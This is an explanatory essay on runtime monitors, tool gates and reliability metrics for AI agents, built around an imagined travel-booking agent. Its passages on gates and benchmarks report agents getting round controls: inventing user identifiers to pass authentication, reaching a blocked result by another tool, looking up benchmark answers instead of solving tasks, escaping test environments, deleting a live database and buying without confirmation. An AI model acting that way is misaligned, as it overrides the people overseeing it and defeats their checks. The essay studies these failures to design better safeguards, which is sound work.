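A halting monitor can therefore stop the company's agent from overpaying, but it can't make the agent pay. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce. After a customer pays, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

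A monitor that can only halt the agent also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the company replaces "eventually answer" with "answer within ten minutes". This is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment. But halting the agent after nine minutes doesn't prevent the violation, because the customer still has no answer after ten. Schneider points out that a limit on the number of steps would be enforceable, because halting the program prevents further steps.

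Halting monitors combine well. Several monitors watching the same program enforce all their rules, because ruling out more runs can never violate a safety property. Engineers can therefore build and verify each one separately. The combination can still make the system useless. Suppose one monitor blocks the agent from cancelling a hotel room until it has booked another, so that no customer is left without a room. The finance department adds a second monitor that blocks a new booking for the same night until the agent has cancelled the old one. Each monitor enforces its rule correctly, but together they prevent the agent from ever moving a customer to another hotel.

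### Monitors that change what a program does

A monitor with more control over the program can enforce more. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, which they model as "edit automata". Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect. If the series is acceptable, the monitor carries it all out at once. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

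Editing monitors can enforce every safety property that a program can check and that allows the system to do nothing. They can also enforce some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness. For example, a rule might require a hotel change to include both one booking and one cancellation. A run with only the cancellation violates the rule, but a later booking can repair it. A halting monitor would have to forbid the cancellation, whereas an editing monitor can hold it until the agent books the new room.

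The method works only if the monitor can delay an action without changing its effect. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and uses the reply. The monitor can't pretend to send the email and wait to see how the program uses the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. They note a similar problem with actions whose effect depends on the time. If the traveller can cancel her £220 room for free until midnight, a monitor that holds the cancellation until 12:05 costs her, or the company, £220.

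If a customer has waited nine minutes, the monitor could also insert a message that an employee will take over. That would guarantee a reply as long as the monitor keeps running, but not an answer to the request.

### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements can't be judged from one run. Suppose a traveller's former partner asks the agent about her trip. If she has a booking, the agent replies, "I can't discuss that booking." If she has none, it replies, "I can't find a booking in that name." Neither reply contains an itinerary, so a monitor checking either one would have no reason to block it. But the difference between the replies tells the former partner whether she is travelling.

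Clarkson and Schneider developed a theory for such requirements in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. A hyperproperty can therefore express requirements that compare runs with each other.

One of their examples is noninterference, a confidentiality requirement from earlier work. In its original form, it requires that removing the commands of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users see. For the travel company, the former partner should get the same reply whether or not the traveller has booked. Checking this requires comparing the actual conversation with the same conversation without her booking, which never happened.

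"Treat identical requests alike" also compares runs, but a violation is easier to demonstrate because two finite runs are enough, such as one in which the agent approves a refund and another in which it refuses the same request under the same conditions. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement 2-safety. They proved that engineers can check it by treating two copies of the system as one larger system. If the copies receive the same request and give different answers, that is an ordinary bad thing in a single run of the larger system.

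The company could use this method in testing by giving two copies of the agent the same messages, with the traveller's booking in only one of their databases, and comparing the replies. Because language models often choose words at random, one comparison proves little. An agent that approves a certain refund 60% of the time gives the same decision twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, so a single pair of runs would miss the inconsistency about half the time. Ten independent pairs would reveal it 99.9% of the time. Differences in wording are harder to interpret, because two replies will rarely match word for word even when the booking has no effect on them.

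A monitor that stores past decisions can do part of this work while the system is running, by comparing each decision with earlier ones on identical requests. If we count a whole month of service as one run, "no two identical requests this month had different outcomes" becomes a safety property. The monitor can enforce it by applying the first decision to all later identical requests, but it will do so even if that decision was wrong. This approach doesn't work for the former partner's question, because the monitor would need to compare against a conversation without the traveller's booking, which never takes place.

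The four requirements therefore need different treatment:

| Requirement | Kind | Evidence of a violation | What a monitor can do instead or as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than the customer paid | safety property | one run, up to the payment | block the payment |
| Eventually answer every valid request | liveness property | no finite part of a run | pass the request to an employee after a set time |
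| Reveal nothing about one customer to another | hyperproperty | a comparison with a run in which the other customer's data differ | enforce a stricter rule about access |
| Treat identical requests alike | hyperproperty (2-safety) | two runs | compare each decision with earlier ones |

The stricter rule in the third row might be that the agent can open only the bookings of the customer who has logged in. This is access control, a safety property. If the agent never has the traveller's data, it can't reveal the data to her former partner. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information leaks work this way, by enforcing a rule that implies the absence of leaks but isn't equivalent to it. But the rule also blocks harmless uses of the data. For example, a father might be unable to ask about his adult daughter's seat on a flight he paid for.

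Halting can even cause a leak. If a monitor blocks a reply only when it mentions a real booking, and tells the customer about the block, the former partner learns that the booking exists. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing some of a system's runs cannot make it violate an ordinary property but can make it violate a hyperproperty. In their example, a program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, chosen unpredictably, so the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. Removing the runs that output an arbitrary 0 or 1 leaves a program that always outputs the secret. A confidentiality result for an agent may therefore no longer hold after the company adds a safety monitor.

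A failure rate is also a property of the whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider classify average response time over all runs as a hyperproperty, because one slow run doesn't determine whether the average is within its limit. Similarly, one wrong refund doesn't disprove a claim that the rate of wrong refunds is below 1 in 10,000. The company can estimate that rate from many runs, but a monitor that checks one request at a time can't enforce the limit unless it can detect wrong refunds and block them.

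### Simplex and run-time assurance

Blocking an action is enough when the system can safely do nothing. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so its monitor needs a backup controller to switch to. The Simplex architecture, proposed in the late 1990s, therefore pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simpler, verified one, and switches to the simpler one when the complex one is about to cause trouble.

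*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but they can't verify a fast one. The fast program can rearrange the list only through an intermediary that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. When it finishes, a quick pass checks that the items are in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if the fast program is full of mistakes or is replaced by a person sorting by hand.

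A flight controller is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha writes that the monitor can instead check whether the command would keep the aircraft in a state from which the simple controller can keep it stable. The monitor rejects commands that might not do this and allows the rest, even though they may be incorrect. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The new controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the second could handle.

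Aviation now uses the broader term run-time assurance. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) defines it as monitoring combined with a function that the monitor can trigger, such as a recovery, an alarm or a shutdown. In one system already in service on military aircraft, the "complex controller" that the monitor guards against is the pilot. The system warns pilots who are about to fly into the ground, and if the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and steers the aircraft onto a safe path.

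Engineers normally gain confidence in software through its design and development. For functions they can't assure this way, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative. This moves the work of assurance to the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the draft standard by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues. Brat and Pai add that a monitor doesn't remove the existing obligations to assure the system it monitors.

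### Conditions for relying on a monitor

The theory and the aviation guidance imply six conditions for a separate monitor to enforce a safety rule. The monitor must be able to observe the relevant states and check the rule. A safe state must be reachable, and there must be enough time to reach it. The system must not be able to bypass the monitor or interfere with it.

The height at which a monitor must intervene usually depends on how long detection and recovery take. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 100 metres per second, the recovery manoeuvre uses 300 metres of height, and the monitor needs half a second to detect the danger and take control. The aircraft loses another 50 metres in that half-second, so the monitor has to act at 350 metres or higher. Engineers add a margin for measurement error, but if it is too large, the system will take control from pilots who are flying low on purpose.

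Nagarajan and colleagues describe how engineers check that the system can always reach a safe state. For every condition in which the complex function will operate, there must be a monitor that can detect when the function misbehaves and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, engineers must build it or forbid operation under those conditions. Brat and Pai similarly recommend verifying the fallback from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it.

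The last two conditions come from computer security as well as aviation. Schneider requires that the monitor receive every relevant step the program takes and that the program be unable to change the monitor's rules or records. Brat and Pai want the monitor to be as independent as possible of the system it watches, so that one cause can't disable both.

For the travel agent, the conditions are much easier to meet for a refund limit than for a hotel change:

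| Condition | Refund limit | Hotel change at night |
|---|---|---|
| Observable state | payment records show all earlier refunds | booking records don't show where the traveller is |
| Checkable rule | a sum and a comparison | "a suitable room" needs judgement |
| Reachable safe state | the money stays with the company | only while she still has one of the rooms |
| Time to switch | the payment can wait | until the free cancellation ends or the new hotel fills up |
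| No way around the monitor | vouchers and credits must count as refunds | the agent must be unable to cancel by email instead |
| Freedom from interference | the agent must be unable to edit payment records | the agent must be unable to mark a room as booked |

The third and fourth rows show an advantage of software tools over aircraft. The agent changes nothing in the outside world until it sends a tool call, so a monitor can often stop it between two calls and take as long as it needs. Stopping helps only if the state between the two calls is safe.

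### Permissions, spending limits and gates

The simplest limit is to withhold a permission. Schneider cites the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access it needs for its task. If the travel agent's login doesn't allow it to open other customers' bookings, neither a mistake nor a prompt injection can make it open them with that login. The company can check the login's permissions without running the language model.

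Spending limits allow an action but restrict its size. How useful they are depends on what they count. Suppose legitimate refunds total £20,000 on an ordinary day and £30,000 on a busy one, so the company sets a daily limit of £35,000 for all customers together. The fraudster who claims 50 refunds of £300 takes £15,000, which fits under the limit on an ordinary day. On a busy day, the same fraud uses up the limit and leaves honest customers waiting. A daily limit of £500 per customer would cap the loss from one account at £500 without delaying other customers' refunds, although a fraudster with thirty accounts could still take £15,000.

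Neither kind of limit can express a rule such as "change a basic-economy booking only if the airline has cancelled the flight". Engineers can enforce rules like this by putting a gate in front of each tool to check every proposed call. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment, a rule can check whether the amount exceeds a threshold and, if so, require the user's confirmation.

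Companies usually write their policies in ordinary prose, and translating them into rules by hand is slow. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a way to compile these policies into gates, which make decisions within microseconds while the agent is running, without calling a language model. The gates rely only on facts from tool results and the user's messages, not on the agent's claims. This is sensible because an agent that wrongly believes a customer has confirmed a cancellation will propose it confidently. However, a user's message is good evidence that they agreed to something, but it doesn't reliably show who they are.

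A gate can block most violations without greatly increasing the number of tasks completed properly. Suppose the travel agent completes 900 of 1,000 requests, but breaks a rule in 60 of them. A gate stops 54 of those violations (90%). In 20 of these cases, the agent finds a permitted way to finish the task, and in the other 34 it gives up. The gate also wrongly stops 10 requests that the agent would have completed properly.

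| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed within the rules | 840 | 850 |
| Completed by breaking a rule | 60 | 6 |
| Completed in total | 900 | 856 |

Total success falls by 44, while success within the rules rises by 10. The rise of 10 is the number of recoveries minus the number of wrongful blocks. If the agent had recovered in only 5 cases, success within the rules would have fallen from 840 to 835, even with the gate stopping the same number of violations.

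These numbers are invented, but researchers have started to measure the same quantities on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) separates safe from unsafe successes, records how often agents recover after a block, and reports a persistent gap between safety and capability. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a case where deterministic gates improved both safety and capability. The tools in its benchmark accept calls that break the policy, and the score depends on the final state of the records, so one forbidden change can silently make a task impossible to complete. If a gate blocks that change, the agent can still complete the task.

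The two findings are compatible. Blocking an action doesn't reduce task success if the action would have ruined the task anyway, but it does if the agent knows no other way to finish. Part of the improvement in *Reason Less, Verify More* reflects how the benchmark defines success. A company that measured customer satisfaction instead might see a decline, because some customers are more satisfied when the agent breaks the rules for them.

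*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that no current system reliably bridges the gap at scale between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. It mentions models that pass an authentication check by inventing user identifiers, and models that reach an unsafe result by another route after a gate blocks the direct one. Both cases violate the conditions for a monitor. In the first, the gate accepts the user identifier from the agent when it should get it from the login system. In the second, the gate guards only one tool, but several tools can produce the outcome the rule concerns.

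### Where the separation weakens

The gate enforces the rule that engineers wrote, which may not be the one the company meant. Schneider illustrates this with a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if engineers have identified every way to send a message, including obscure ones. The travel company likewise has to identify every way to give a refund. It can state "never refund more than the customer paid" as a sum, but someone has to decide whether that sum includes a free upgrade worth £80, given as an apology after a full refund. The gate can then apply that decision consistently.

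A gate cannot fully enforce rules that depend on judgement. The company may want to waive a cancellation fee "in cases of serious hardship", but no field in the booking record shows whether a case is serious. A gate can limit the waiver to £200 and one per customer per year. Within those limits, the agent still decides whether to grant it, so the company has to test those decisions statistically, like any other behaviour of the model.

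Engineers can also use a second model to make the judgement. *NOMOS* describes PolicyGuard, an earlier system that automatically turns policy documents into checklists but uses a language model to verify compliance. This covers more of a written policy, but the monitor can make errors, so it no longer provides a guarantee. It may miss the same problems as the agent, and hostile text in a hotel listing can reach it too. If the company uses both kinds of check, it should report them separately so that nobody mistakes a measured success rate, such as 95%, for a guarantee.

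Even a simple gate with formally verified code depends on its data. If it gets departure dates from the booking tool that misreads them, it will repeat the agent's mistake.

The most serious difficulty is that halting can itself cause harm. The refund check followed its rule when it held the traveller's £220 until morning, but she lost her room for the night. A higher limit would have helped her, but a different rule will cause the same problem for another traveller.

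The company could use a better design, based on Simplex, in which a simple program takes over an interrupted hotel change, books the nearest available room under £250 and alerts the employee on duty. Like the slow sorting program, it would often give a worse result than the agent, which might have found a quieter hotel for less. It also couldn't help if every hotel were full, so the agent should still book the new room before it cancels the old one.

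## Dividing the reliability of AI agents into measurable properties

A monitor can stop the travel agent from overpaying, but the company still has to find out how well the agent works within its limits. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of test requests correctly. The first fails on every group booking and succeeds on everything else. The second has an 80% chance of getting any given request right. The company can send group bookings to an employee and leave the rest to the first agent, but it can't predict which requests the second agent will get wrong.

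An average success rate doesn't show this difference. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues proposed twelve metrics that could show it.

### Four dimensions taken from engineering

The researchers settled on four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry, railways and process control: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Flight software has to be consistent, giving the same output every time. Carmakers test robustness by checking how a vehicle copes with broken sensors and bad weather. Nuclear engineers make failures predictable by modelling thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimating how likely each one is. Aviation sets stricter targets for failures with worse consequences, which the researchers treat as a matter of safety.

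Of these properties, predictability changes meaning the most between engineering and AI. Nuclear engineers try to know in advance how a plant can fail, whereas Rabanser and colleagues measure how accurately an agent rates its own success. A railway signal that turns red when it loses power is predictable in the engineers' sense, although it reports no confidence. Conversely, an agent might rate itself accurately even if its engineers don't know how it will fail.

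Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as the umbrella term, where the 2004 taxonomy uses "dependability". They leave out availability and maintainability, which they think depend more on the computers that serve the model than on how the agent behaves. They also don't estimate the probability of correct service over a stated time, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent or what requests and conditions it will face. They call their metrics a "working operationalization" and expect more formal definitions to follow.

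### The twelve metrics

In the table below, p is the share of repeated runs in which an agent solves a given task. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
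| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − average difference between the mixes of actions in two runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−average ratio of standard deviation to mean, for cost, time and so on) | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with tool faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
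| Robustness | Environment | accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompts | accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
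| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity on tasks with a violation | 0.39–0.88 |

The two action metrics can differ a lot. Suppose the travel agent looks up a booking, cancels it and then pays the refund in one run, but pays the refund before cancelling in the next. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so they score 1 for types of action. Turning one sequence into the other requires changing two of the three steps, so they score 0.33 for order.

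Calibration and discrimination also measure different things. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every request and gets 90% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, so an employee can't use its confidence to choose which requests to check. The Brier score combines the two properties. Subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, it gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²), or 0.91, for this agent.

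The researchers average the two action metrics into one action score, then average that with the outcome and resource scores to get the consistency score. The robustness score is the average of its three metrics, and the predictability score is the Brier score alone. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety.

### How the researchers tested the agents

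OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked on 165 GAIA tasks, questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. It also worked on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. The researchers left out the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each remaining task makes up almost 4% of the τ-bench set, so small differences between agents on τ-bench mean little.

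Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off random word choice where they could, and they warn that this may make agents look more consistent than they would be in real use. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o reworded each instruction five times, with realistic typos and abbreviations, and a program changed formats (for example, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM") or made tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for rule violations.

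While preparing the final version, Princeton University's team found that agents could get the answers to GAIA tasks without solving them. One file they could open contained the correct answer, and some agents went directly to websites that host the answers. The team blocked access to both and added a missing component, without which agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Problems like these can distort several metrics at once. For example, an agent that looks up the answer every time will seem both accurate and consistent.

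The results don't cover the latest models. The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the team hadn't yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. Commercial leaderboards such as Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* and Surge AI's *DAYJOB* now list GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, none of which has scores in the tracker. The same Princeton team has stopped adding new models to *HAL*, its general agent leaderboard, to concentrate on measuring reliability.

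### What they found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of model development raised accuracy much more than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, the Princeton University team found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than the models they replaced.

The size of this gap depends partly on the scales. In the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But an agent that starts at 0.69 can gain at most 0.31. Reliability still lags, but by less, when progress is measured by the shortfall from a perfect score. The highest-ranked agent's shortfall is 70% smaller than the lowest-ranked agent's for accuracy (25.4% versus 83.3%) and 58% smaller for reliability (0.13 versus 0.31).

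All 15 agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. The researchers call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a weakness in planning. Part of the difference may come from the scoring formulas. An agent that follows the usual order but does every step twice would score 1 for types of action and 0.5 for order when compared with a normal run.

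Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. Another possible explanation is the formula for outcome consistency, which uses only success and failure. An agent that fails a task in five different ways counts as perfectly consistent, with a score of 1. If it improves to solving the task half the time, its score drops to 0. The least accurate agent in the tracker, which solves 16.7% of tasks, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80.

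Most agents handled tool faults well, and eight of the 15 scored 1.00. Rewording caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can run a completely different web search. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than rewording.

However, the fault test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault, but the program that injects the fault then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent receives a fault on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of its calls. In a task that takes ten calls, the agent has about an 81% chance of receiving no faults.

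The robustness formula can also miss changes in which tasks an agent solves, because it compares only total accuracy. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 8 out of ten with the original wording and tasks 3 to 10 with new wording. Its robustness score is 1, although the result changed on four tasks.

Recent models, particularly Claude models, have become better calibrated. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it solved from those it failed, has improved on τ-bench but not clearly on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most agents did no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The tracker's most accurate agent scores 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee good discrimination.

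The agents also rated their confidence only after finishing, so at the travel company a low rating would come after the agent had sent the refund. To use these ratings to decide which requests an employee should see, the company would have to hold each payment until the agent had rated its work.

Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. The paper describes most violations as low or moderate in severity, but ten of the 15 agents in the tracker have a harm score of 0.50 or less, so their violations averaged at least "medium" on the researchers' severity scale.

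### Whether consistency is independent of capability

Rabanser and colleagues write that all four dimensions are "independent of raw capability". For example, the travel company's two agents both succeed on 80% of attempts overall but have different scores. The first has p = 1 on 80% of requests and p = 0 on the rest, so (2p − 1)² is 1 for every request and the agent scores 1. The second has p = 0.8 on every request, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36. If each agent gets five attempts at every request, the first still solves 80% of requests at least once. The second solves nearly all requests at least once but gets only 33% right on all five attempts.

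Consistency and accuracy are therefore distinct in definition, but accuracy limits how low consistency can go. Let a be the average of p over all tasks, which is the agent's accuracy. The average consistency is then

(2a − 1)² + 4 Var(p)

A variance can't be negative, so consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.36 at 80%, which is the second agent's score. An agent with 95% accuracy must score at least 0.81, even if its failures are completely random.

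A fairer comparison between agents of different accuracy would measure how far each agent's score lies between its minimum and 1. That fraction is Var(p) / (a(1 − a)), which is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. It also equals ρ, the correlation between two attempts at the same task, which reduces the value of repeated test runs.

Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. If n runs are independent, the measured score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/n on average. When an agent solves a request half the time, its true score is 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the measured score averages 0.2. The travel company's second agent, whose true score is 0.36, would average about 0.49 over five runs. If the tracker's outcome scores have the same bias, correcting it would lower their range from 0.55–0.87 to about 0.44–0.84.

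The formula is new. The preprint mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs on every task scored 0 and would now score 0.36. Four readers reported the mistake. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75% for 14 models in *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint. Because the formula has changed, those scores are not comparable with the ones in the tracker.

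### How much the overall score adds to accuracy

A public review of the preprint on PREreview asked whether the twelve metrics measure separate things or count the same strengths more than once. It suggested checking the correlations between them, which the tracker's scores allow in a rough way:

| | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |
| Predictability | 0.93 |
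| Overall reliability | 0.92 |

The three dimensions correlate only weakly or moderately with each other, between about 0.2 and 0.4, so they don't seem to measure the same property. But predictability varies far more between agents than the other two do, so it influences the ranking more even though all three have equal weights. As a result, the overall score mostly follows accuracy.

Predictability rises with accuracy partly because it is measured using the Brier score. If an agent reports 100% confidence on every task, one minus its Brier score equals its accuracy. Both could rise from 50% to 80% without the agent getting any better at recognising its mistakes.

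These correlations come from rounded scores for 15 agents, so the smaller ones are very uncertain; the 95% interval for robustness runs from about −0.24 to 0.71. The correlations also can't show that accuracy causes the rest. But they suggest that the travel company would learn more from the separate metrics than from the overall score, and that it should compare agents of similar accuracy.

### Why safety stays outside the average

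The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of tasks with violations. GPT-4o grades each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert the grades to weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If one task has several violations, only the worst counts.

Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall average because an average can hide rare but serious harm. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores on other properties can't compensate for a poor safety score.

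However, the safety score is also an average, so it can hide whether violations are rare and severe or frequent and mild. Suppose one travel agent has violations with severity 1.0 on 1% of requests, and another has violations with severity 0.25 on 4% of requests. Both score 0.99. On 1,000 requests a day, the first might permanently delete ten customers' bookings, while the second might make 40 small mistakes that an employee can correct. In a milder example from Princeton University's tracker, two agents both score 0.98 for safety and broke rules on 4% of tasks, but the average severity was 0.29 for one and 0.55 for the other.

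The weights also depend on the researchers' judgement. The instructions to GPT-4o class exposing personal data as a high-severity error, graded 6 to 8, but the researchers convert that range to the "medium" weight of 0.5, so one leak counts the same as two tasks with minor errors. PREreview's reviewer adds that nobody has fully established how reliably the AI judge grades harm. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to check the scores against human judgements.

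They deliberately use "safety" narrowly, to mean how severe the consequences are when an agent fails or breaks a rule, so the measure misses harm that involves neither. The agent that cancelled the £220 hotel room too early was following its procedure and might get a perfect score. Compliance also falls when an agent skips an identity check but the caller is the real customer, even though nobody is harmed. Counting that violation is useful because the next caller might be a thief, but compliance measures obedience to rules more than harm.

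### Two objections and the researchers' replies

Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models would make separate measures of reliability unnecessary only if they were perfectly accurate. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely claim full confidence. But current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests. Until agents reach it, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

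Their reply is right about the nature of failures but goes too far for outcome consistency, because rising accuracy starts to force consistency up well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 99% accuracy, the minimum outcome consistency is already 0.96. But 99% accuracy still means ten wrong outcomes a day for the travel company, so it matters how the agent fails. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the nature of their failures stops mattering. They present this as their view, not as a result.

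The same essay concedes that the slower progress may not be slow in absolute terms. If the trend in the preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming assistant shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt badly when one of them stops working. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight any metric that conflicts with their purpose. They say an unattended agent has to meet a higher standard than a coding assistant because its output takes effect immediately, while a programmer reviews the assistant's suggestions.

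This flexibility is sensible, but it makes a single ranking less meaningful because each user would weight the metrics differently. The travel company probably wants the same refund decision every time but doesn't care whether the agent looks up the fare or the booking first. It could set a minimum for outcome consistency and ignore the order of actions. It should also set a minimum for accuracy, because an agent could be perfectly consistent by refusing every refund.

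### Recoverability, governability and four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues start with the same four dimensions and add two, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep memories. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Possible measures are the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it and how often attempts to undo an action succeed. Governability is whether people can audit and restrict the system's decisions over time, and whether they can trace and delete the information it has stored.

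Both additions matter for an agent. The travel company may be able to reinstate a cancelled flight within an hour but may never get a hotel room back, so two equally frequent mistakes can do very different amounts of harm. If a customer asks for her passport number to be deleted, the company also needs to know whether a copy remains in the agent's memory.

These properties depend more on the system as a whole than on the model. For example, whether a mistake can be undone depends on whether the airline allows changes for 24 hours. That would be hard to score on a leaderboard that tests models in a simulated airline, which may be a good reason for each company to measure it separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave out maintainability for similar reasons, but a company that has to repair its agent needs to consider it.

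The four failure levels from Pan and colleagues' FMEA worksheet divide the problem differently, by where a failure arises. Suppose the payment service times out after sending a £300 refund, and the travel agent sends it again:

| Level | What happened | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | the payment service didn't confirm the first refund | a more reliable connection |
| Operating loop | the agent retried without checking whether the money had gone | a required check before each retry |
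| Conduct | the agent paid more than it had authority to pay | a separate limit on total refunds |
| Network and governance | nobody reviewed duplicate payments until the next morning | an immediate alert to an employee |

One incident can therefore appear at all four levels, as Pan and colleagues say of the cyber evaluations in which agents escaped their test environments. Two of the levels, the operating loop and conduct, are particularly close. The operating loop covers whether the agent carried out its checks and stopping rules, and conduct covers whether its actions stayed within its authority. An agent could skip a check and still act within its authority, or complete every check and then exceed its authority.

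The levels are most useful for choosing a repair. A low robustness score shows that rewording causes failures, but not whether the company should change the model, the program around it or the permissions. The fourth level also covers failures that no test of a single agent would find. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which passing a task down a longer chain of agents led to more breaches of authority, even though the agents completed more of the work.

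### NIST's longer list

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) takes a wider view. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed. Pan and colleagues use the framework mainly for its four management functions (govern, map, measure and manage). The three lists match only roughly:

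| Concern | Rabanser and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency and robustness | two dimensions | two dimensions | mostly within "valid and reliable" |
| Predictability | a dimension | a dimension | no separate entry |
| Safety | reported separately | a dimension | a characteristic |
| Recovery after failure | not scored | recoverability | partly within "resilient" |
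| Audit and control | not scored | governability | partly within "accountable and transparent" |
| Resistance to attack | outside the study | part of testing and failure analysis | within "secure and resilient" |
| Privacy | some rules in the safety tests | part of the conduct level | a characteristic |
| Explainability | not scored | checks on reasoning | a characteristic |
| Fairness | outside the study | no separate entry | a characteristic |

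Rabanser and colleagues avoid the word "trustworthiness" because it usually includes fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, which they didn't set out to measure. Their list is shorter than NIST's, but each entry has a formula. The travel company could use NIST's list as a reminder to check whether its agent refuses refunds more often to customers who write poor English, which none of Rabanser and colleagues' twelve metrics would show directly. But NIST gives no single formula for fairness, so the company would have to choose its own measure.

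### What would show that one division is better

Rabanser and colleagues offer some evidence that their division is useful. They match their metrics to three incidents, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, an OpenAI agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They conclude that testing with the metrics could have revealed each weakness before release.

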